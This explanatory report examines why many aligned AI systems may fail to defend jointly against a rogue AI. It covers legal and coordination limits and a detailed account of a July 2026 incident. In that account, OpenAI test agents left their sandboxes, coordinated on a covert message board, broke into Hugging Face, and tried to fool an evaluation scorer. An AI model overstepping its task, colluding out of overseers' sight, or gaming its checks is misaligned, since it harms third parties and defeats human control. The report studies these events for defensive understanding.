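# Legal, privacy and coordination limits on joint defence by AI systems

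## Why might many aligned AIs fail to act as one defender?

In joint defence, AI systems with different owners act against a common threat, whether or not they are under a single command. Writers on AI safety focus most on the threat of a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims against its operators' wishes and outside their control. A defender AI is one that people use to detect or contain a rogue AI or other attacker, or to repair the damage. Each defender has a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. The principal of a phone assistant is normally the phone's owner, and that of a program guarding a bank's network is the bank.

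Even if engineers learn how to build powerful AI safely, somebody may still release a dangerous system. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI developer Anthropic, treats this "deployment problem" as a separate task in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*. One dangerous system might then face many safe ones. The worry has some basis, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

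### The argument from numbers

The optimistic view is that the safe systems would win, because there would be more of them and none would lag far behind. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took this view in an interview with TIME in January 2024. Asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate built that urge into an AI, he said it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, well-behaved systems would take the bad one down, much as police and armies do.

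Two months later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun explained why he expected good AI systems to keep up with hostile ones. He argued that many groups will build advanced AI gradually, some of them will make it controllable, and no single system will leap far ahead of the rest. In his example, a hostile AI spreading propaganda would first have to get past each person's own assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam. His keynote at UN Open Source Week 2026, which Doug Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), doesn't mention the AI police. He still thinks the dangers are overstated and wants a wide diversity of assistants.

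Karnofsky is more guarded, though he lists "AI checks and balances" among his reasons for hope in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. Some AIs would look for security holes and patch them before a hostile system could use them, while others would criticise another system's plans or audit its behaviour at random. He argues that an AI would have little reason to keep the holes it found secret, because training would reward it only for revealing them and several rivals would be searching at the same time. But he says the arrangement could fail if the AIs coordinated against people, or if the dispute between accuser and accused became too hard for a human to referee. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reports that Karnofsky puts the odds of a good outcome at about 50% if humanity stays reckless.

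*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has a branch in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's abilities roughly where they were. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can surely fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors. He estimates that defensive measures could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20 (about 4 from cleaner air, 3 from telling infected people at once, and 1.5 from stronger immune systems), which would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. He adds that the defence doesn't have to be perfect,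 because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a strong position.

Buterin says this depends on three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all of their defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. He calls both the scenario and his own argument speculative.

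The aligned systems may not need a majority. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein ask what happens if each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all others, there is a 10% chance that the winner shares those values. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth will advocate for humanity, and people may keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. But the AIs might also fight long wars with human civilian casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs to one.

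These arguments are a reason to think an attacker would have more to fear in a world of many capable AIs than in a world with one, but they conflate two kinds of work. In LeCun's spam example, each AI shields its own owner, and the benefits add up without any coordination. Finding a rogue AI that has spread across other people's machines, and shutting it down, requires access to those machines, shared evidence and agreement about the target. The TIME interviewer came close to this difficulty by objecting that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of freely available AI. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons, which rather concedes the point. A police force works because it has legal authority, a dispatcher and uniforms that other officers recognise, and armed householders can lack all of these even when they far outnumber the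 police.

### Aligned with whom?

The argument from numbers relies on counting "aligned" AIs, so it depends heavily on what "aligned" means. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano defined the word narrowly, calling an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific term "intent alignment".

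Christiano's definition of alignment covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. He compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what their employer wants. The assistant is still aligned if they buy apples because they believe the employer likes them, even if the employer prefers oranges. Similarly, an aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. Christiano deliberately sets aside the separate problem of working out what is right for everyone.

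An intent-aligned AI tries to do what a particular operator wants, so AIs aligned with two rival companies can work against each other without either being misaligned. They share a goal only where their operators share one. Suppose a haulage firm's AI notices that a rogue AI is spreading through a competitor's servers. The firm may prefer to stay out of it because it fears a lawsuit, wants to save money, or would not mind seeing the competitor suffer. An intent-aligned AI may well warn the firm that this is short-sighted, but then it stays out too. If it intervened anyway, it would be acting against its operator's wishes and outside its operator's control, as a rogue AI does, and other defenders would have good reason to treat it as one.

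Intent alignment also doesn't put every AI on the defending side. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some owners may want their AI to take over, perhaps because they believe it would run the world better or that an adversary's AI will take over otherwise. Such an AI is not rogue, since it does what its owner wants, but it is still an attacker, and counting all aligned AIs as defenders would wrongly include it.

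### Five conditions for helping

A defender AI must meet several conditions in turn before it can help stop an attack beyond its principal's own systems. It must see the threat, which may appear only in someone else's data. It needs permission to act from whoever runs the machines in question and from the law, which in practice restrains the defender but not the rogue. If a human must approve the action, the approval must come in time to prevent the damage. Other defenders must recognise it, so that they share evidence with it and do not mistake it for part of the attack. Finally, its principal must be willing to spend money and accept risk for a common cause.

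A failure at any of these steps removes a defender from the response, so modest losses compound. In an example with 100 defenders, the percentage at each step applies only to those that passed the previous one.

| Condition | Share that passes | Defenders left |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the threat | 60% | 60 |
| Has permission to act | 50% | 30 |
| Gets approval in time | 50% | 15 |
| Other defenders recognise it | 70% | 10.5 |
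| Has a willing principal | 60% | 6.3 |

About 6 of the 100 defenders act. The percentages are made up to illustrate the arithmetic and are not real-world estimates. Each step in the table lets through at least half of the defenders that reach it, yet more than nine in ten drop out overall. Even if every approval came in time, the final number would only double, to between 12 and 13. A clear majority acts only when pass rates are high across the steps. With 90% passing at each step, 59 defenders remain.

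The chain also takes time, which matters in a model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein that compares three durations: how long the leading AI needs to prepare an attack, how long a later AI needs to prepare its defence, and how far the later AI's development lags behind. The attacker wins if the attack time is shorter than the lag and the defence time together, so the defender has to prepare faster than the attacker by enough to make up for its late start.

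In one of their examples, the average attack takes 30 units of time, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3, so the defender is ready at 18 on average. Given the spread that the two philosophers assume around each average, the attacker has only about a 0.3% chance of finishing first. If legal advice, sign-off and checks on other defenders' identities add 12 units to the defence, that chance rises to one half. With 20 extra units it is about 97%. These inputs are invented, like the percentages in the table, but the example shows how procedural delays can erase a comfortable technical lead.

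### When one defender is enough

The number of defenders that act may be the wrong test. If a single successful defender can end the attack, 6 out of 100 is more than enough. In the worked example, each defender has a 6.3% chance of acting. If those chances were independent, the probability that none of the 100 acted would be about 1 in 670.

The defenders are unlikely to be independent. Many may run on the same few models, under the same laws and with the same developer-built filters, so a rule that stops one will tend to stop the others. In the extreme case, either all 100 act or none do. The average is still 6.3 defenders per crisis, but in about 94 of every 100 crises no defender acts.

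A defender's position can matter more than the number of defenders. A cloud provider, which rents out computers in its data centres, can cut off machines that it owns. It has much less trouble getting permission than an outsider would, and it does not need other defenders to recognise it first. Setting the shares for permission and recognition to 100% in the example raises its chance of acting from about 6% to 18%. It must still notice the problem, somebody must still approve the shutdown, and the company must be willing to disconnect what may look like a paying customer. It can also cut off only its own machines, whereas a rogue AI could spread to any server it manages to hack. One provider might therefore stop an attack that depends on its data centres but only hinder one that has spread elsewhere.

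A rogue AI that works through many copies of itself has coordination problems too. Copies on separate machines see different things and need a channel to divide the work and settle conflicting plans. A defender might detect or block each message. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests guarding or cutting communication lines as one way to make collusion among AIs harder. It is hard to say how much this reduces the rogue AI's advantage. Copies of one model presumably begin with much the same aims, and they have no separate owners or lawyers to consult. Their difficulties would be greatest where defenders control the network between them, but scattered defenders with narrow permissions mostly lack that control.

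The same post describes a "single domain theorem", under which an attacker defeats the whole defence by winning in any one domain that is enough for a takeover. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, but it means that one success may be enough for the attacker, as it may be for a single decisive defender.

### What the limits are for

The limits that hinder joint defence also protect people from AI that somebody misuses. Relaxing them would let defenders see more, enter more systems, act without waiting, answer a common call and overrule reluctant owners, but it would also weaken that protection. Privacy rules that may hide an attack from a defender also stop the defender's owner from reading strangers' messages. The ban on entering other people's machines forbids some helpful repairs as well as ordinary break-ins. Waiting for human approval slows a rescue, but it also slows an AI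 that has misjudged the situation or come under an intruder's control. An AI that obeys only its own principal may not join the common defence, but neither can a government or a large company conscript it against the person who relies on it.

Limits on joint defence may leave a rogue AI with few opponents, but removing them could make those opponents dangerous. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* says that more permissive rules for defensive AI would help but could themselves be a threat. It also predicts that the public backlash against an AI that breaks the law will grow with the AI's power, and suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might have to take over the world before it could act even slightly outside the law. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could subvert a top-down defence and use it to attack. Karnofsky's checks and balances depend on AIs not combining against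 people. AIs that can find one another, establish trust and act together within minutes would be far better at joint defence, but they would also have much of the skill needed to combine against people.

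## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about AI defence?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and AI tools did much of the defending. The companies on both sides have since published detailed accounts. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks step by step on their own, and nobody had told these agents to attack an outside company. The attack was therefore a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant action that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed and breaks the limits set on its task or its oversight.

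### A weekend break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software, then retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag to prove it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It kept the agents in isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, that had no direct internet access. The sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, a shared service from which agents installed software packages.

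Agents had been misusing Artifactory for two months before the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed both problems around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had internet access again and a new message board.

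On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset designed to expose secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon they could run commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Over the weekend they also copied some private data and four private code repositories.

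Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

### The defence and the refusals

An AI system raised the alarm. Hugging Face explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a language model sorts the output of its security monitoring to separate real signals from daily noise, and that several of these signals together revealed the break-in. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but the agents had probably been inside since the previous Saturday. Its list of repairs includes alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

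AI agents then did most of the reading for the investigation. They worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible given the volume of evidence. The company explains in its later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in the blogger skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that a skilled human could have exploited the same weaknesses. The attacking agents differed in trying far more paths. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered led nowhere, and the few that worked were hidden among the failures.

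Hugging Face began its investigation by sending the logs to leading models through their developers' commercial services. Because the logs were full of real attack commands, provider safeguards (the filters and refusals developers use to limit what users can do) blocked the requests. Hugging Face says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so Hugging Face avoided the outside filters and kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house.

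These refusals show that defenders who rent their AI need the developer's permission, as well as legal permission and the consent of whoever runs the machines. Hugging Face owned the machines and the logs and was willing to act, but the models it first tried refused because their developers' rules did not allow the work. One developer's filter could therefore block many victims' defence work at once.

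The security training company SANS thinks the refusals are a better reason to study the case than the break-in itself, because heads of security will recognise the problem at once. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. That advice suits a company whose business is hosting AI models, but a small hospital is unlikely to have the hardware or staff to follow it. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which opens its cyber models to approved defenders, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and begun the analysis without that access.

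Hugging Face complained that its own work was being blocked while no usage policy bound the attacker. The attacker's models came from a company that sells filtered models to the public and had turned the filters off for a test. At the time, Hugging Face wrongly guessed that the attacker was using either an unrestricted open-weight model or a jailbroken hosted one.

### How 1,200 agents worked together

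OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their investigators' six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

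An agent with an impossible task started the board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. They soon divided up the work, and one agent became a coordinator. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, and some ran experiments that risked their own test results to get information for the group.

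A mixture of broken tasks and persistence seems to have caused the attack. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the answers, and described the whole intrusion as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues agree about the cheating but think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer ran no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

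The group of agents was disorderly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent complaining that another's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Agents also adopted goals from one another with little checking. One paused after noting that its instructions did not cover an attack on an outside company, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Defender AIs that accepted instructions so readily would be easy to turn against the people they were protecting.

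Still, the agents' success weakens the hope that many copies of an AI would struggle to coordinate. They had advantages over defenders with different owners, since they could all write to the same service, many ran on the same model, and all were trying to satisfy the same scorer. Their dependence on one channel was only a temporary weakness. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory happened to wipe the first message board, but the agents had built another about a day after testing resumed.

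The counts are estimates. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the account of the missed warnings relies largely on OpenAI's own statements.

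### How the defenders found each other

The defenders had nothing like the agents' message board. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

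On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, when they still had no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The next day they searched files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, found Hugging Face credentials, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. While investigating, it had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies compared these traces and worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

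Identifying the source took a week from the end of the intrusion, although comparing the traces took less than a day. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, did not know where they had been. Routinely exchanging traces might have exposed the link sooner, but only if OpenAI had first searched what its agents had stored.

Separate ownership was only part of the problem. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May, the on-call staff who let the test continue in June and the leaders who handled the July outage all worked for the same company. Yet those leaders did not know that the board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. No privacy law or commercial rivalry kept these people from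 sharing what they knew, so putting defenders under one owner or a common command would not be enough to ensure that they combine their evidence.

Each company could also act only within its own systems. Hugging Face drove the agents out of its systems, but it had no way to stop other agents from attacking OpenAI's internal network, which they continued to do between 13 and 19 July, gaining administrator control of a research cluster there. OpenAI could have ended the attacks at any point by shutting down its tests, but it didn't realise it needed to.

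### Who had to wait for a warning

The attack affected several groups that needed to hear about it. The maker of Artifactory, a company called JFrog, needed to know that its software had a flaw, Hugging Face needed to know who had attacked it, and Hugging Face's users needed to know that their access tokens might be at risk. The published accounts give these dates:

| Who needed to know | First harmful act | Company recognised the problem | Warning given |
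|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, about the flaw that agents used in June | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | 6 July |
| Hugging Face, about the source of the attack | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July |
| Hugging Face's users | 11 July | Hugging Face, about 13 July | 16 July |

JFrog waited ten days for OpenAI's warning, and Hugging Face waited nine. OpenAI gave each warning within about a day of understanding what had happened, so catching the problem earlier would have saved more than a week, compared with a day at most from a strict deadline for reporting known incidents. For users the delay was shorter and split more evenly, with about two days to discover the attack and three to announce it. At the time of the announcement, Hugging Face had not finished checking whose data the attackers had reached. It later concluded that the only customer content they had accessed was solutions to security challenges,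 held in five datasets.

OpenAI could conceivably have warned Hugging Face earlier. On 26 May, in an unrelated test, its agents had used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's website. If OpenAI had noticed and reported this, Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks' notice that OpenAI's agents could reach its systems. Owners of other services may have waited longer than Hugging Face to be notified. The agents used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and on 28 July, 15 days after it ended, OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services.

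OpenAI says its present monitoring, which uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, when it already knew what to look for, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, one defender AI in the right place would have helped more than faster cooperation between the two companies.

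### How far was this from a rogue AI attack?

The agents fit the definition of a rogue AI, but they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, and neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report any attempt to seize wider power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while exploring what it could do.

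This narrow aim probably made the defence easier. The agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. The agents also left logs on a third party's computer that they had taken over as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while removing the agents, and its reconstruction of the 17,600 actions depends on them. An AI that expected people to investigate it would have had good reason to erase the logs, and the investigation might then have taken far longer than a few hours.

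Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it and OpenAI made contact, as OpenAI acknowledges. The defenders may also have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably before Hugging Face noticed anything, and they do not know why. The remaining agents continued into 13 July, but the attack was weaker by then. OpenAI could also switch off the attackers at their source once it understood the problem, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the model that did most of the damage. No single operator could do that to a rogue AI running on machines with many different owners.

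The attack casts doubt on the idea that well-behaved AIs will win because they outnumber hostile ones. Hugging Face used its own staff and AI tools to defend against about 700 hostile agents. Most other AI systems could not see the attack, and the hosted models that Hugging Face turned to for the analysis refused to do it.

One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. It says human attackers will probably use groups of agents like these on purpose. Such an attacker would have no reason to contact the victim and ask it to replace the stolen passwords, which is how Hugging Face learned who had broken in.

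## What may a defender AI lawfully do on other people's systems?

In July 2026, Hugging Face could remove OpenAI's agents from its own servers, but it had no right to follow them into OpenAI's. The same limit applies to any defender AI. Its owner may defend their own network, or hire a security company to do it, but entering someone else's computer without consent is generally a crime, even when an attack is coming from that computer.

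Suppose a rogue AI takes over a bakery's server and uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital's defender AI may block traffic from the bakery, change the hospital's passwords and delete any hostile programs already on the hospital's systems. It may also warn the bakery, the company that hosts the server, and the police. It may not log into the bakery's server and delete the rogue AI there without the bakery's agreement, which could be delayed if the bakery is closed for the weekend.

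### What the statutes forbid

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (official text on govinfo), which makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or five in more serious cases, such as when the information is worth more than $5,000. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including machines abroad that affect American commerce.

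Causing damage is a separate offence, and the Act defines damage as "any impairment" to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Deleting the rogue AI from the bakery's server arguably counts as damage, since the rogue AI is a program. Installing a security patch that stops the bakery's till from working might also count. Knowingly sending code to cause damage deliberately can bring up to ten years in prison if the damage affects ten or more computers within a year. A defender AI following a rogue AI from server to server could reach that number in minutes.

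The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not self-defence or rescue. Victims can also sue. A loss of $5,000 within a year is enough to support a claim, and it can include the cost of responding to the intrusion and checking for damage. The hospital could therefore owe the bakery money even after a flawless repair, because the bakery would have to pay someone to find out what the intruder had done.

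British law sets a similar limit. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or ten for unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether deliberately or recklessly. The Act has no general defence for well-meant intrusion.

About 80 countries have similar rules under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Members must criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right". According to the treaty's official explanatory report, consent, self-defence or necessity may justify access, but the details are left to national law. The hospital might therefore plead necessity, arguing that it broke the law to prevent a greater harm. A court would rule on that plea only after the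 event, and a court in another country might rule differently, so the defence would offer little reassurance to a company lawyer who has to decide within the hour.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

These laws punish people and organisations, and no country's courts put AI systems on trial. If the hospital's managers tell their defender AI to enter the bakery's server, they are responsible much as if they had typed the commands themselves.

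Responsibility is less clear when an agent breaks in on its own initiative. The American access offences require someone to have acted intentionally, and the British one requires both intent and knowledge. A company that neither ordered nor expected the break-in may lack the required state of mind. The Budapest Convention requires members to hold companies liable when poor supervision allows an offence for the company's benefit, but this provision is written for offences committed by a "natural person", meaning a human being.

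Civil and regulatory law may fill some of this gap. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises companies that a rogue AI incident may create liability for whoever developed or deployed the system and for the organisation that suffers the data breach. It recommends checking for liability under product safety, consumer protection, contract and privacy law.

Courts have had little chance to apply these laws to autonomous agents. As the statutes are worded, though, an owner who deliberately sends an AI to clean the bakery's server seems more exposed to criminal liability than one who carelessly let the rogue AI loose, because the deliberate owner's intent is clearer. The careless owner may owe far more in damages, but the criminal risk could still discourage potential allies from helping.

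### Does the law bind only the defender?

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that these legal limits put a defender AI at a disadvantage against a rogue one. The people who control an intent-aligned AI, or their companies, must obey the law and are liable if they don't, so the defender effectively cannot act outside the law. A rogue AI has no owner restraining it. It can spread to every server it can hack, use stolen money to hire people, and gather resources without asking anyone. LeCun's "good AI" might therefore not be allowed to stop the bad one.

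The threat of prosecution gives owners a reason to obey the law but doesn't guarantee that they will, and an owner who believed that a catastrophe was hours away might well break it. A government could also promise not to prosecute, or pass an emergency law. These possibilities help most once the danger is obvious. A rogue AI would be easiest to remove early on, when it occupies only a few servers, but at that stage it may look like ordinary malware, and no sensible company would risk a criminal charge to delete ordinary malware from someone else's machine.

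The law also restrains the rogue AI indirectly. The people it hires can go to prison, and a court can order a bank to freeze its money or a cloud company to close its accounts. These measures matter less to an AI that no longer needs human helpers or rented computers, but an early rogue AI would probably need both.

The essay's own reply is that a lawful defender may have money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and help from the authorities. Private companies already use some of these advantages. For years, Microsoft has sued unnamed criminals and obtained court orders to take over the internet addresses they use to control infected computers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports growing support for such lawsuits. A company that wins one can cut the criminals off from thousands of infected machines without entering any of them. The method works only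 if the attacker uses addresses that a court can reach and the company has time to go to court.

The amount of help a defender can expect depends on what kind of body runs it. The essay describes five legal forms, modelled on the organisations that already fight human attackers:

| Legal form | What the defender AI could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attackers | Few legal options outside those systems |
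| Police | Act against an AI that breaks the law | Must wait for a crime, and can act only on its own state's territory |
| Army | Act against foreign threats under the law of war | Typically cannot act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Run secret operations at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Other states may retaliate if they discover them |
| Sovereign | Take over functions of the state, within its constitution | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

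Most defender AIs today work for the equivalent of the security company, the form with the least reach. The forms further down the table have wider powers, but they are also more dangerous if someone captures the defender or it turns out to be misaligned. According to the essay, even an AI police force could do nothing about an AI that gained control entirely by legal means, for example by persuading people to hand over power.

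The owner of an AI may not own the computers it has reached, so the essay is only partly right that defenders would have legal permission to stop an AI if its owner agreed. OpenAI could agree to shut down its agents in July 2026, but it could not authorise anyone to enter Hugging Face's servers. Stopping a rogue AI on 10,000 machines with different owners would require consent from thousands of owners, or one authority that can act without it.

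### How the FBI cleans private machines

In the United States, a federal judge can authorize access to other people's systems. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. The FBI has used warrants to delete malware from private machines without first asking their owners.

In 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' programs from other people's servers. The hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email, and left behind web shells, small programs that let them control a server through a web page. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March, and many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of American servers still had web shells in April. A federal court in Texas issued the warrant on 9 April. According to the Justice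 Department, the FBI then copied each web shell as evidence and sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell.

The FBI deliberately kept the operation narrow. It did not repair the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware, which lowered the chance of breaking something on machines it did not run. But if an owner did nothing, the server remained open to the next attacker and any other malware stayed on it. The FBI tried to inform owners by email afterwards.

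The second case involved PlugX, malware that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used to steal information. One version spread through USB sticks and kept infecting machines after its operators had apparently lost interest. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired, for about $7, an internet address that infected machines still contacted for commands. Around 100,000 machines a day were soon contacting Sekoia. The malware included a command that made it delete itself.

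Sekoia could have sent that command to every machine, but that would have meant altering strangers' computers around the world. Instead, it offered to let each country's authorities decide for their own territory. US prosecutors obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, about eleven months after Sekoia took over the address. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The FBI first tested the command to check that it did not affect legitimate files, and it informed owners through their internet providers.

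The PlugX case supports the argument that lawful defenders have resources of their own, since a legal purchase and the cooperation of the French police gave them control over malware on several continents. It also shows that permission to act can come slowly. The American warrants covered only machines in the United States, although Sekoia had seen infections in about 170 countries. Under the Budapest Convention, investigators may access data stored in another member country if the data is public or someone with lawful authority over it consents. Otherwise, they normally have to ask that country for help.

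A prepared court could surely act faster than this, and nobody treated PlugX as an emergency. But in both operations the malware stayed in place, which a rogue AI probably wouldn't do. In 2021 the FBI could identify each web shell by its location on the server, and in 2024 it could use PlugX's own delete command. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, so a warrant that listed their locations in the morning could have been out of date by the evening.

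### Repairs that spread by themselves

A defender that copied itself from machine to machine could keep up with a spreading attack, and someone tried this in August 2003. A worm, Blaster, was infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed but many owners had not patched. About a week later, a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the machine and searched for others. Its author had programmed it to remove itself at the start of 2004.

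Welchia caused serious disruption anyway. Each copy sent out a stream of messages to find more computers, and the combined traffic clogged the networks the worm was supposed to protect. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems, and in September the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours. Even owners who wanted the patch could not choose when their computers restarted.

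Most of the harm came from Welchia's search for new machines rather than from the repair, so its author could have reduced the harm by making the worm spread slowly. Some risk would have remained, because no author can test a program on every network it might enter. Slower spread would not have changed the legal problem, because Welchia would still have done to each computer what the hospital's defender may not do to the bakery's, even if its author meant well.

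A modern version of the idea appears in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation. The paper looks at measures the United States might take alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. Two of the measures are self-spreading AI tools.

The first, "digital vermin", would be programs that weaken the rogue AI indirectly, by invading the same computers and using up their processing power on useless calculations. They would need strong hacking skills and the ability to change themselves as the rogue AI fought back. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but Vermeer notes that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

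The second, a "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue AI on infected systems and remove it. It would have to be able to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control or aligned with people. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because the restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. But the hunter might have an important advantage in computing power, because it could start with whole data centres that its operators had lawfully set aside for it, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from hacked devices.

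Vermeer examines whether these tools would work but does not analyze their legality. Either tool would enter computers around the world without the owners' consent. A private company that released one would face the same charges as Welchia's author. An American agency might have authority under American law, but other governments could still treat the intrusion as a crime or an attack.

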